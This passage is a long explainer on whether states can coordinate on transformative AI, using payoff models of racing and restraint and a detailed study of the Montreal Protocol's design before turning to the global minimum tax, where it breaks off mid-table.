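# Can states coordinate on transformative AI? The Montreal Protocol, the WTO, the global minimum tax and nuclear arms control as precedents

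## The problem of coordination and how to compare precedents

International coordination on artificial intelligence is the attempt by states to agree on how they, and the companies within their borders, develop and use the technology. No treaty yet limits the development of the most capable systems, so supporters and skeptics of such a treaty argue largely from agreements on the ozone layer, trade, company taxation and nuclear weapons. Each of these subjects has a regime, meaning a set of international rules and the bodies and procedures that run them. Whether these regimes are a guide to AI depends on what states would be agreeing about and what would tempt them to stay out or cheat.

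Transformative AI is AI whose effects on the economy and on security would be comparable to those of the industrial revolution. Karnofsky (2016) set out the idea in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, while planning grants for the Open Philanthropy Project. He gave three ways a system could qualify. It could do everything human scientists do in developing a technology that then drives such a transition. It could perform, at roughly human cost, the work that makes up most full-time jobs or more than half of all wages. Or it could drive the transition itself, as a surveillance system or an autonomous weapon might. None of the three requires AI that thinks like a person or matches people at every task.

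Defining transformative AI by its effects is useful for discussing the stakes but awkward for a treaty, because nobody can observe effects on that scale until they have happened. Proposed limits tend instead to target frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models at a given time) and compute (the processing power used to train and run them). Inspectors can count compute in chips or in arithmetic operations (FLOP).

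### What states might agree on

The most demanding agreement states could make is to limit AI development. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, includes Miotti and Wasil's proposal for a global cap on compute, which a new international organisation would monitor and enforce. Safety standards would let each state set its own pace of development but specify the tests and precautions that developers must apply. Governments could also agree to warn one another when an AI system had caused serious harm or escaped human control. Finally, states could share the benefits by giving countries that build no frontier AI access to it or a share of its earnings.

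The literature review *International AI Institutions* makes a finer division into seven functions: building scientific consensus, building political consensus and norms, coordinating regulation, enforcing standards or restrictions, stabilisation and emergency response, joint research, and distributing benefits or access.

These undertakings need different institutions. *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023) matches eight functions of international bodies to the purposes they might serve. In its scheme, harmonising national regulation requires only a body that sets standards and helps states apply them, while managing geopolitical risk requires monitoring compliance and controlling inputs such as chips. A regime could be excellent at harmonising regulation and still have no capacity to manage geopolitical risk. So the success of common technical standards in civil aviation, a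 frequently cited case, shows little about whether rivals would accept a cap on compute.

The divisions overlap. A safety standard that requires a developer to spend six months on testing has much the same effect as a limit. Shared benefits can also serve as a side payment, which is money, technology or extra time given to a state to make joining worthwhile.

### An example with two states

The basic obstacle to restraint is free riding, which means benefiting from others' restraint without restraining oneself. If most states hold back from building a dangerous system, a state that carries on is safer too, and it keeps its lead. Experimenters have reproduced this pattern in games where players contribute to a common good. According to *Economic Games* in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, many such experiments began with cooperation, which collapsed after several rounds as free riding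 came to dominate. Cooperation became stable once players could pay to punish free riders, though the net gain was low and punishment was worthwhile only after many rounds.

Suppose that two states, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. The numbers below are payoffs in arbitrary units, with A's first.

| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A restrains | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A races | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

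If B shows restraint, A gets 3 from restraint and 4 from racing. If B races, A gets 1 from restraint and 2 from racing. Racing is better for A either way, and the same holds for B, so both race and get 2 each, although both would prefer the 3 they would get from mutual restraint. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) gives the general condition as T > R > P > S, where T is the payoff for defecting (here, racing) alone, R for mutual cooperation (restraint), P for mutual defection and S for cooperating alone. Mutual racing is the only stable outcome, meaning that neither state can gain by changing only its own choice. This can happen without either state being malicious or mistaken, and a promise of restraint doesn't change the payoffs if nothing backs it.

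If an agreement imposes a penalty, p, on a state that races alone, racing alone is worth 4 − p, which is less than the 3 from mutual restraint once p exceeds 1. The states are then in an assurance game, in which each prefers restraint if the other also shows restraint. *Assuring Cooperation* (2010), a conference paper, ranks the outcomes of such a game for each player, from best to worst, as mutual cooperation, lone defection, mutual defection and lone cooperation. With a penalty of 1.5, the payoffs here follow the same order: 3, 2.5, 2 and 1.

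The penalty does not, however, change the payoffs when both states race. If A expects B to race, A still gets 1 from restraint and 2 from racing, so it races. Mutual restraint is now stable, but so is mutual racing, and which one results depends on what each state believes the other will do. If A thinks that B will restrain with probability q, restraint is worth 3q + (1 − q) to A, and racing is worth (4 − p)q + 2(1 − q). Restraint is better when q is greater than 1/p, so a heavier penalty lowers the trust A needs but never to zero. With a penalty of 1.5, A must be more than two-thirds confident that B will restrain. With a penalty of 3, it must be more than one-third confident.

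When both states race, nobody in the example is left to penalise them. If a penalty could be imposed in that case, setting p above 1 would make racing the worse choice whatever the other state did. *Assuring Cooperation* makes a similar point about the all-powerful sovereign whom the philosopher Thomas Hobbes thought necessary to keep the peace: it makes sense to fear the sovereign only if enough other people will fear him too. On this account, practical cures for a prisoner's dilemma leave the parties in an assurance game. Punishment is even harder to arrange among states, and *Reward and punishment in climate change dilemmas* describes it as widely recognised to be very hard to implement in international agreements.

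The table gives each state two motives to race. One is greed, because racing raises a state's payoff from 3 to 4 if the other holds back. The other is fear, because racing raises its payoff from 1 to 2 if the other races. The penalty deals with greed. A guarantee that lifted the payoff of the state left behind from 1 to above 2, perhaps through a share in the benefits, would deal with fear. With both in place, restraint would be the better choice whatever the other state did. The guarantee's weakness is that it would fall due just when the other state had raced and won, and the winner would have to honour it.

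Repetition can also help. Suppose the game goes on indefinitely, and each state restrains itself until the other races, after which it races in every round. A state that races first then gets 4 in that round and 2 in every later round, instead of 3 in every round. If it values each round at least half as much as the round before, it gains nothing by racing first, so restraint can hold without an outside enforcer. This gives some hope for long rivalries between patient states. It gives much less if a single round of racing alone could yield a permanent lead, because later retaliation would then be no deterrent.

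### Whether AI is this kind of game

Pessimists hold that AI rivalry is a prisoner's dilemma. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formalizes their case by defining a state's security as its own AI capability minus some positive multiple of its rival's. Under this formula, any state that pauses alone loses security, and every state cuts safety to the minimum. The conclusion follows from the formula, but the formula has no term for a disaster that would strike both states.

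*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that can race towards superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability in nearly all economically relevant work) or pause. In the model, racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The result depends on how bad each state thinks that catastrophe would be, the gap between the two states, the winner's advantage and how uncertain the technology is. If the states expect little enough harm, only racing is stable, especially when they are nearly level. If they expect enough harm, both pause out of self-interest. In the intermediate range, the result is either an assurance game, in which each state will pause if it expects the other to, or a lopsided case in which the leader pauses while the laggard races to overtake it. The paper is a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and two of its authors belong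 to the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, find a similar pattern by a different method. Their two players are firms that choose how fast to develop while safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and the risk of a common disaster appears once the leading firm gets ahead of that knowledge. When the risk is low, racing is an equilibrium, but lasting mutual restraint is not if the firms start level. In a middle range, racing and pacing are both equilibria. When the risk is high, pacing is still an equilibrium, but all-out racing no longer is. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to competition between the United States and China, though they do not model it.

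Some arguments for restraint have slightly stronger conclusions than their payoffs support. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) start with a standard prisoner's dilemma and revise the payoffs because they think races are more dangerous and leads less decisive than proponents of racing suppose. The payoff for racing alone drops from 4 to 3 and for mutual racing from 2 to 1, while mutual restraint stays at 3 and being left behind at 0. They conclude that racing no longer dominates. Racing is indeed no longer strictly dominant, but racing alone ties with mutual restraint and mutual racing is still better than being left behind, so a state never does worse by racing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy classes such a game as a weak prisoner's dilemma. Restraint needs some further advantage to become the better choice, and the added benefits that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum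 expect from cooperation might provide it. These models differ mainly in how bad the players think a shared disaster would be and how much they expect a lead to be worth, neither of which can be derived from the mathematics.

The game also depends on what the parties are trying to coordinate. *GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, treats races for capability as prisoner's dilemmas, the adoption of safe practices as an assurance game, and the setting of standards as a plain coordination problem, in which each party gains by conforming once the others do. A regime that solved a plain coordination problem never had to overcome the temptation to cheat that a limit on AI would create.

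### What an argument from precedent has to show

To argue that a regime worked and that a similar one would therefore work for AI, one has to show two things. The first is that the regime caused the result, since restraint that states would have shown anyway is not evidence that their treaty worked. The second is that whatever caused the result is also present in the case of AI.

Both can be hard to establish even for the most popular example, the Montreal Protocol, which protects the ozone layer. *Earth stewardship* attributes its success in part to the threat to restrict trade with states that stayed outside, which is the same kind of penalty as in the two-state example. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* points to easier circumstances: a danger the public could grasp, agreement among scientists, reasonable substitutes for the chemicals, and benefits that exceeded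 the costs for most countries and justified even unilateral action by some influential ones. A state that gains from acting alone is not in a prisoner's dilemma. Both explanations may be partly true, but they have different implications for AI. If the trade threat explains the success, an AI agreement needs some good that outsiders want and members can withhold. If the substitutes explain it, the agreement needs a way to obtain most of the benefits of AI without the dangerous systems, which a chip embargo would not provide.

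It is easier to defend a more modest use of precedent, as evidence that similar mechanisms are politically and practically feasible. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites earlier agreements for its articles in this way, while acknowledging that they do not guarantee the mechanisms would achieve their purpose with AI. For example, inspections of nuclear plants show that states can admit inspectors, but not that inspectors could find a hidden training run.

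Failures need the same scrutiny, since a treaty's collapse counts against an AI agreement only if the same cause would be present again. The selection of precedents can also skew the comparison. Greenspon (2020), in *Learning from the past for designing AI global governance systems*, compares eleven arrangements, from the Outer Space Treaty to the Forest Stewardship Council, and acknowledges that most of them are successes. A sample of mostly successes can reveal little about which features distinguish them from failures.

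### Five questions and four regimes

Greenspon compares his cases by the role of non-state actors, the barriers to entry, the importance of national security and the ease of avoiding the rules. For agreements among rival states, five questions better reflect the incentives in the two-state example.

1. Who gains from restraint? A government that profits from holding back even on its own needs no penalty, and one that expects a decisive lead may need a very large one.
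2. What can the parties observe? Verification, the means by which parties check that others keep an agreement, determines how much a penalty is worth. A penalty of 2 with an even chance of detection deters no better than a certain penalty of 1. Fudenberg and Koh find likewise that the longer a firm can hide its progress, the harder restraint is to sustain.
3. What do holdouts lose? A holdout is a state that refuses to join, as distinct from a member that breaks the rules. *Long-Term Climate Treaties with a Refunding Club* separates the incentives to join with a serious commitment, to stay and to comply, and a regime may supply one without the others.
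4. How fast do the rules change? A limit written for one generation of a technology may miss the next.
5. Does the agreement bind the strongest state? The leader may have the most to gain from racing alone. If its payoff for doing so were 6 and not 4, the penalty would have to exceed 3, and weaker states would have to impose it.

The answers for AI can go out of date. In 2020 Greenspon described the barriers to entry in AI as relatively low. By 2026 Roussel and colleagues justified a model with only two states on the grounds that computing infrastructure and talent are concentrated.

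This comparison draws mostly on four regimes. Twenty-four countries negotiated the Montreal Protocol in 1987, and all members of the United Nations later ratified it, according to *Accounting for unintended consequences of resource policy*. The protocol phases out chemicals that destroy the ozone layer and backs the phase-out with a trade measure, a restriction on trade with states that stay outside an agreement or break it. Governments agreed the global minimum tax in 2021 through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD). It sets a 15 per cent minimum for the taxation of large multinational companies, and its backstop rule lets other states apply that minimum when one state does not. The World Trade Organization (WTO) settles disputes between its members through expert panels. It can permit authorised retaliation, in which a winning complainant imposes trade sanctions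 up to a fixed value, but its appeals court no longer functions. Nuclear arms control combines the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 with treaties between Washington and Moscow on their own arsenals, the last of which, New START, expired in February 2026. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the International Atomic Energy Agency applies safeguards, meaning accounting and inspections to check that nuclear material is not diverted to weapons.

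The no-precedent view rejects all four precedents as models and holds that AI needs institutions of a new design. People who hold this view may still think coordination is possible. *International AI Institutions* associates it with some especially ambitious plans for comprehensive global regimes, and with untried mechanisms such as regulatory markets, in which governments set the required outcomes and licensed private firms compete to supply the oversight.

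## The case for the Montreal Protocol as the model

Supporters of the Montreal Protocol as a model believe that a treaty can make joining in a state's interest. If they are right, an AI agreement does not have to wait until rival governments trust one another. Its drafters need rules that leave a state worse off outside the agreement than inside it, and that increase the disadvantage of staying out as each new member joins.

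The economist Scott Barrett has made this argument in detail, though about climate change rather than AI. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, Barrett (2008) sets three tests for a treaty. States must join it, members must comply with it, and both must hold even though the treaty requires substantial changes in behaviour. Passing one or two of the tests is easy. For instance, a treaty that requires nothing will have many members and perfect compliance. In Barrett's view, Montreal passed all three tests, while the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement on greenhouse gases, failed all three.

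### From a hypothesis to a treaty

Manufacturers first used chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) in refrigerators, because the alternatives were flammable or toxic, and later in air conditioners and, above all, aerosol cans. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued that CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and release chlorine, which destroys the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. The danger to health was easy to grasp. Sunstein (2007) recounts in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that a 1971 estimate had linked a 1 per cent loss of ozone to 7,000 more cases of skin cancer a year.

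American consumers soon cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In 1978 the United States, which then accounted for nearly half of world CFC use, banned CFCs as propellants in non-essential products. European governments refused to follow. Sunstein attributes much of their resistance to industry, particularly in Britain, which earned foreign exchange from CFC exports and was home to Imperial Chemical Industries, one of the largest producers. In 1983 the United States began asking other countries to adopt its aerosol ban, a change that would have cost Americans little or nothing extra. The talks were still deadlocked at the end of 1984.

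Governments nevertheless agreed the Vienna Convention in 1985. The Stimson Center's *The Remarkable Story of the Montreal Protocol with Lessons for Cyberspace* describes it as a framework convention, which required no direct action but obliged members to cooperate on measures for later protocols. That year, scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by 40 per cent between 1957 and 1984. This "hole" alarmed the public and changed the negotiations. NASA and the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) concluded in a 1986 review that continued growth in CFCs would cause large ozone losses.

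The Reagan administration was divided over strict controls. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) wanted them, but the Office of Management and Budget was skeptical. The Senate voted 80 to 2 for aggressive action. According to Sunstein, a study by the President's Council of Economic Advisers helped settle the matter. It found that the value of preventing deaths from skin cancer far exceeded the cost of controls, using either the EPA's or the industry's cost estimate.

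Negotiators signed the Protocol in September 1987, and it entered into force in January 1989. At first it only required developed countries to freeze their consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level and halve it by the end of the 1990s. The members agreed in London in 1990 to end that consumption by 2000, and in Copenhagen in 1992 they brought the date forward to 1996.

The Protocol's most recent extension, the Kigali Amendment of 2016, covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs). Industry had adopted HFCs as substitutes because they do not harm ozone, but they are potent greenhouse gases. By 2025, 164 parties had ratified the amendment, and WMO expects it to avoid up to 0.5 °C of warming by the end of the century. The Protocol now does more than protect the ozone layer, and Zaelke (2026), in *How the Montreal Protocol Saved the World Twice*, treats this as a reason to use it again.

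### The devices

Article 16 of the Protocol required ratification by at least eleven states that together accounted for at least two-thirds of the world's 1986 consumption of the controlled substances before the treaty could enter into force. A government could therefore ratify early without the risk of bearing the cost nearly alone. The consumption requirement mattered more than the number of states, since eleven small consumers could not have brought the treaty into force on their own.

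The protocol limits consumption as well as production. It defines consumption as production plus imports minus exports, so a country that makes 100 tonnes, imports 20 and exports 30 consumes 90. From 1993 members could no longer subtract exports to non-members. If all 30 tonnes went to non-members, the same country's consumption would count as 120, and it would have to make deeper cuts elsewhere to stay within its limit. This gave producers in member countries a reason not to sell to non-members.

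Article 4 bans trade with non-members in the controlled chemicals and in products that contain them, such as refrigerators. The drafters also considered banning trade in products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronic parts cleaned with a CFC solvent. Barrett reports that experts judged this ban impracticable, and the parties never adopted it. Non-members that could show they were meeting the limits were exempt from the trade measure, so it penalized states for their use of CFCs and not simply for refusing to sign.

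The Montreal Protocol gave poorer countries more time and money to comply. Article 5 let developing countries with low consumption per head delay each control by ten years, but they still had to reach the same end point as everyone else. Barrett (2009), in *Negotiating the Next Climate Change Treaty*, contrasts this with Kyoto, which set no limits for developing countries. The Multilateral Fund, which the parties created in 1990, pays the "agreed incremental costs" of compliance, such as the extra expense of converting a refrigerator factory to another coolant. Rich countries contribute according to the scale that the United Nations uses for its own budget, and by 2009 they had paid in more than $2.5 billion.

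The parties can update the Protocol through amendments or adjustments. An amendment, which can add new chemicals, binds only the states that ratify it. An adjustment tightens the limits on chemicals already covered and binds every member about six months after notification, without new ratification. If the parties can't reach consensus on an adjustment, a two-thirds vote can adopt it, provided that majorities of both the developed and the developing countries are in favor. By Barrett's count, the parties adjusted and amended the agreement seven times in the eleven years after 1987.

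Expert panels supply the evidence for these decisions. Article 6 requires the parties to review the controls using scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. The first four panels drew on several hundred experts from developed and developing countries, according to the United Nations Environment Programme (UNEP 1989). The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, which later took over the technical and economic work, includes people from the industries that use the chemicals. Once it identifies a workable alternative to a chemical, the parties can phase that chemical out. Barrett thinks this encourages companies to invent alternatives, because they can expect a successful one to trigger the next phase-out, which would create a market for it.

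The non-compliance procedure is mild by comparison. A committee of ten parties hears cases brought by other members, the secretariat or the offending state itself, and usually responds with a timetable and an offer of help. The parties can also suspend a member's privileges under the treaty, including its right to trade as a member. Russia tested the procedure in 1995, when it warned that it would miss the 1996 deadline. The parties tied international aid to a phase-out plan and sought limits on Russian exports, and Russia closed its CFC plants in 2000, four years late.

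### Why joining paid

Barrett's explanation depends on how the trade measure works as membership grows. Suppose twenty identical states are deciding whether to join. A state that stays out saves 6 units by not replacing CFCs, but loses 1 unit of trade benefits for each state that joins.

| Other states in the treaty | Saved by staying out | Trade lost by staying out | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
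| 0 | 6 | 0 | Stay out |
| 3 | 6 | 3 | Stay out |
| 6 | 6 | 6 | No difference |
| 7 | 6 | 7 | Join |
| 19 | 6 | 19 | Join |

A state benefits from joining the treaty once more than six others have joined. Each new member then gives the next a stronger reason to join, until all twenty states are members. But this is an assurance game, so the outcome in which no state joins is also stable, and the practical difficulty is getting the first seven members.

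A minimum number of ratifications for entry into force can keep the treaty from unravelling. If the treaty takes effect with four members, each has three partners and would save 6 but lose only 3 by leaving, so the treaty unravels. With a threshold of eight, each member has seven partners and loses by leaving. The eighth state to ratify also knows that its decision brings the whole treaty into effect, so it compares its own cost of 6 with the benefit of restraint by all eight states, which is a better bargain than restraining itself alone. *Towards a Better Climate Treaty* (Barrett, 2002) criticises the Kyoto Protocol for setting its threshold too low.

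By the same arithmetic, the Multilateral Fund reduces the number of members needed before a poorer state will join. A poorer state that saves 10 by staying out would join only once more than ten others had. If the fund pays such states 4 for joining, staying out is worth only 6, and the state would join once more than six others had. Barrett adds that compensation leaves developing countries no worse off than they would be without the treaty, so a threat to punish those that stay out looks less like coercion.

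All of this assumes that members would impose the ban even though they would lose business too. Barrett argues that they would, because of leakage, the movement of production to states outside the agreement. If a member would lose more by trading with an outsider, as its own factories lost sales to unregulated ones, than by cutting the outsider off, it gains by imposing the ban. The parties never had to restrict trade with a holdout in earnest, and Barrett takes this as a sign that the threat was credible.

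It is reasonable to infer that the threat worked, but this was not observed directly, and the threat would also have gone unused if no country had needed deterring.

### National interest and substitutes

The main rival explanation is that the most important state wanted the treaty anyway. Barrett's *Environment and Statecraft* reports 1988 EPA estimates of what CFC controls were worth to the United States, in billions of 1985 dollars.

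| | Benefits to the US | Costs to the US | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The US makes the cuts alone | 1,373 | 21 | 1,352 |
| All parties make the cuts | 3,575 | 21 | 3,554 |

On these figures, the United States gained from restraint whatever others did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. Most of the benefit came from deaths avoided over more than 150 years, so its size depends on how heavily one discounts the future. Sunstein says the analysts chose a fairly low rate.

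The cost estimate was also open to dispute. Lieberman's *The High Cost of Cool* (1994), a critical study from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, put the cost of the accelerated phase-out at $44.5 billion to $99.4 billion over a decade for American refrigeration and air conditioning alone. The National Academies' *Policy Implications of Greenhouse Warming* (1992) gave a much lower figure of about $2 billion a year for the whole country. The estimates differ in coverage and price year, so the comparison is rough. But even Lieberman's upper figure is about 7 per cent of the benefit the EPA expected from the United States acting alone, so the benefits of restraint exceeded the costs for the United States under either estimate.

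Sunstein infers that American self-interest, rather than the force of law, largely drove the Protocol's success. He notes that many countries had cut their CFC emissions before the treaty took effect, and by more than it required. This is a strong reason not to treat Montreal as proof that a treaty can restrain states that want to race.

The same table also shows that the United States needed a treaty, because cuts by the other countries were worth another $2.2 trillion to it. The American calculation did not apply to China and India, which used little CFC per head in 1987 and expected to sell their people many refrigerators. Both stayed out at first. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the London meeting had created the Multilateral Fund. American self-interest can explain why Washington pressed for a strong agreement, but not why China and India accepted one. The timing suggests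 that the money mattered. It is less clear how much Article 4's trade threat added, since it had been in the text since 1987 and had not been enough to bring them in.

An executive of DuPont, the largest CFC producer, had told a Senate panel that the ozone hypothesis was "purely speculative". But in 1986 the company supported an international freeze on emissions, and it and other producers later promised to end production. Sunstein considers the reasons for this change unclear but suggests several likely ones: the companies had made progress with substitutes, CFCs were not especially profitable, public opinion had turned against the companies, and American producers expected to outsell foreign ones in the market for substitutes. Some Europeans suspected that the American producers had already developed substitutes in secret.

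Even if substitutes for CFCs came before the treaty, it did more than ratify a change in the market. Companies had begun looking for substitutes under pressure from public concern and American regulation, and a replacement that costs more than CFCs sells poorly while CFCs remain legal. The National Academies' analysts assumed the new chemicals would cost two to three times as much. DuPont warned that an agreement had to be as broad as possible, or other manufacturers would move production to countries outside it. A company with a replacement to sell therefore had a commercial interest in a universal ban with a penalty for countries that stayed out. Barrett concedes that the starting conditions were "unusually favourable", partly because the producers of CFCs were also best placed to make their replacements, but he maintains that the treaty's design still made a huge difference.

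The two accounts can be reconciled. National interest and the prospect of substitutes led the leading state and its companies to negotiate, and the treaty's provisions then drew in countries that had less reason to join. An AI agreement could borrow those provisions to draw in other countries, but they would not bring the leading state and its companies into negotiations.

### What happened to the ozone layer

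Countries have phased out 99 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to a WMO calculation reported in Infostart's *Fény az alagút végén* (2026). The atmosphere responds slowly because CFCs stay in it for decades. WMO's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* reports that levels of ozone-depleting substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000, relative to levels before the ozone hole.

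The Scientific Assessment Panel reviews the evidence for the parties about every four years. In its last full assessment, from 2022, the panel expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2040 in most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic, if current policies continued. The full text of the next assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to NOAA's *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026).

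The size of the ozone hole in any one year is a poor guide to progress. In 2025 it was the fifth smallest since 1992, and in 2026 it was the largest in a decade, at 10.5 million square miles. The Pulse of NH's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) reports that American government scientists attribute the 2026 size to unusually weak weather systems, which had failed to break up the polar vortex, the ring of cold wind in which the ozone loss occurs. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research, estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting substances had remained at their peak. His estimate is better evidence of the Protocol's effect than the ranking is, although it understates that effect, since the chemicals would have kept increasing without controls.

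### The CFC-11 case

The most serious known breach began around 2012. CFC-11 had been commonly used to make insulating foam, but governments had reported almost no production of it since 2006. In 2018 Stephen Montzka of the American atmospheric agency NOAA and his colleagues reported in *Nature* that its concentration in the air was falling only about half as fast as it had before 2012. They calculated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, or a quarter. Leaks from old foam and refrigerators could not plausibly account for a rise that large, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 again. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had grown, which placed the source in the north, and measurements in Hawaii pointed towards eastern Asia.

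A few weeks later the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, published interviews with Chinese foam manufacturers who admitted using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal alternatives.

In 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and his colleagues traced at least 40 to 60 per cent of the global rise in emissions to eastern China. They took measurements from stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma, and used models of the winds to work out where the polluted air had come from. Emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, and most of the increase came from around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. The team could not locate the source of the rest of the global rise, because few stations were close enough to other possible sources.

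Chinese authorities inspected factories and shut down illegal producers. Global emissions in 2019 were about 18,000 tonnes below their 2014–2018 annual average, and a fall in eastern China accounted for much of the decline, according to two further papers published in *Nature* in 2021. The parties did not impose trade restrictions on China.

The CFC-11 case supports the regime in one respect, since members discovered a violation, traced it and saw it largely stop within about three years of the first report. But it also qualifies Barrett's 2009 statement that compliance had been nearly perfect. The violation had gone on for about six years before anyone published evidence of it, and official production figures did not reveal it. It was detected because CFC-11 spreads through the atmosphere, so scientists in South Korea could measure Chinese emissions without China's permission. An AI training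 run releases no comparable substance that other countries could measure.

The violators were companies that were also breaking Chinese law, and the government had little reason to protect them. The episode is therefore weak evidence about what would happen if a government itself cheated.

### How far the comparison with AI holds

CFCs were unusually easy to ban. A refrigerator with a different coolant still keeps food cold, so consumers gave up very little. Any government could check the measurements of ozone loss, and the damage threatened people in every country. CFCs also gave states no power over one another. Armed forces did use some of the controlled chemicals, notably halons, which put out fires in aircraft and tanks, but a state that gave up halons before its rival did not risk conquest or lose its place in the world economy.

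Frontier AI differs on nearly all of these points. Its military and economic value is a large part of why governments want it, and nobody has a substitute that provides the same benefits with an agreed level of safety. Its gravest predicted harms have not occurred, so skeptical governments have no evidence comparable to the 40 per cent ozone loss over Antarctica. The closest resemblance is that a handful of companies build frontier models, much as a few large firms dominated the CFC market, so a treaty would have to change the behaviour of relatively few organisations.

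A defender of the analogy can reply that the protocol's mechanisms may work for AI even where the circumstances differ. A threshold for entry into force, for example, protects early members whatever the treaty covers. Josephine Schwab takes this view in a comparison of climate and AI governance on the Effective Altruism Forum. She recommends that an AI agreement make exit costly through conditions on market access or liability rules, which would serve the same purpose as Montreal's trade measures. She would also make specific capability thresholds legally binding, because Montreal's scientists gave policymakers measurable indicators to act on. She acknowledges, however, that the speed of AI development has made such benchmarks hard to set.

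Other comparisons concern the form of the agreement. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach* (Villalobos and Maas, 2024) proposes a framework convention on AI, the type of treaty that governments used at Vienna in 1985. It favours a hybrid that combines a wide scope with specific obligations where states already agree. Those obligations would correct a weakness of the Vienna Convention, which by itself required almost nothing. Microsoft's *Global Governance* is more sceptical of such comparisons and recommends asking which functions AI governance needs rather than which institution is the best analogy. The reply about devices is largely consistent with that advice, since it treats the Protocol as a set of parts.

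Some parts of the Montreal Protocol would be fairly easy to reuse for AI. Expert panels could assess AI too, although they would have to rely on companies for much of their evidence, whereas the ozone scientists could sample the air. The adjustment procedure, which lets a two-thirds majority tighten existing limits, would suit a cap on compute that had to fall as algorithms became more efficient. However, states might hesitate to give a majority that power over a limit that affected their security.

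An AI agreement could enter into force once it was ratified by states that together hold a set share of the world's advanced compute, as Article 16 of the Montreal Protocol did with shares of CFC consumption. Because advanced compute is so concentrated, any sensible threshold would give the United States, and probably China, a veto. This is less of a defect than it sounds, since an agreement that either country stayed out of would have little effect.

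The ten-year delay would be much harder to copy. Developing countries consumed few CFCs in 1987, so letting them wait did limited damage. In AI, the country most likely to claim extra time is China, the nearest competitor of the United States, and ten years would allow it to overtake. Tech Policy Press' *After Paris* describes how Kyoto's exemption for China provoked a backlash from American politicians, who feared their country would become less competitive. Montreal eventually held all countries to the same limits, which avoids the worst of this problem, but only if the country with extra time cannot use it to gain a permanent lead. Money or access to AI systems would be a safer inducement.

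The trade measure may be too weak to hold an AI treaty together. In the example with twenty states, staying out saved a state 6, and the nineteen members could inflict a loss of 19. If the prospect of leading in AI made staying out worth 30, the measure would fail even if every other state joined. Each member would then have to inflict a loss of more than 1.6, perhaps by denying the holdout chips as well as closing its market to the holdout's AI products. Barrett warns that more severe punishments tend to be less credible. Montreal's members had good reason to carry out their threat if necessary, because a ban would have protected their own producers and covered only a narrow class of goods. A ban wide enough to deter a great power from building frontier AI would hurt the members' own exporters and might provoke retaliation.

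The Montreal Protocol's experts also found that members could police trade in products containing CFCs, but not in products that were made using CFCs and no longer contained them. Similarly, members of an AI agreement could withhold chips or model access, but their customs officers could not identify the far larger class of goods designed with the help of AI.

The size of the penalty matters less if the leading states themselves gain from restraint, as the United States did with CFCs. The EPA could estimate that gain from cancer rates and ozone measurements. For AI, the estimate would depend on the probability of a catastrophe, which governments and companies disagree about. DuPont's example also suggests that companies may be more willing to support restraint publicly once they have something else to sell.

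## The case for the global minimum tax as the model

The penalty in the global minimum tax earns money for the governments that impose it, whereas the Montreal Protocol's trade ban would have cost its members some business if they had ever had to use it. People who take the tax as a model can argue that states are able to stop a race to the bottom, in which each relaxes its rules to attract or favour companies, without an international authority strong enough to coerce them. Participating states enact the same minimum in their own law, and the backstop rule covers states that do not.

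A similar race could develop over AI. *International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) warns that states may compete to weaken their safety rules if they think lax regulation will give their companies an edge. If the minimum tax works, it is evidence that governments can end such competition even when each would gain by undercutting the rest.

### How the tax works

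Under the tax, multinational groups with annual revenue above €750 million must pay an effective rate of at least 15 per cent in each country where they operate, so a high rate in Germany does not make up for a low one in Bermuda. Bunn and Bray, in *The Latest on the Global Tax Agreement*, set out the three main rules for collecting any shortfall. The country where the profit arises has the first claim, through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not levy one, the income inclusion rule lets the parent company's home country collect the difference. If the home country does not, the undertaxed profits rule lets other countries where the group operates collect it, divided according to where the group has its employees and tangible assets.

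Part of the profit is exempt from the top-up. The exempt amount started at 8 per cent of the value of tangible assets, such as factories, plus 10 per cent of payroll costs, and both rates fall to 5 per cent over ten years. Countries can therefore still use low taxes to attract real activity, but they gain much less by attracting profits that exist mainly on paper.

Suppose that a subsidiary in a tax haven earns €100 million and pays €5 million in tax. Its rate is 5 per cent, which is 10 percentage points below the 15 per cent minimum. If its payroll and assets allow it to exclude €20 million, the top-up is 10 per cent of the remaining €80 million, or €8 million.

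| Who applies the rules | Who collects the €8 million | Haven's revenue | Company's total tax |
|---|---|---|---|
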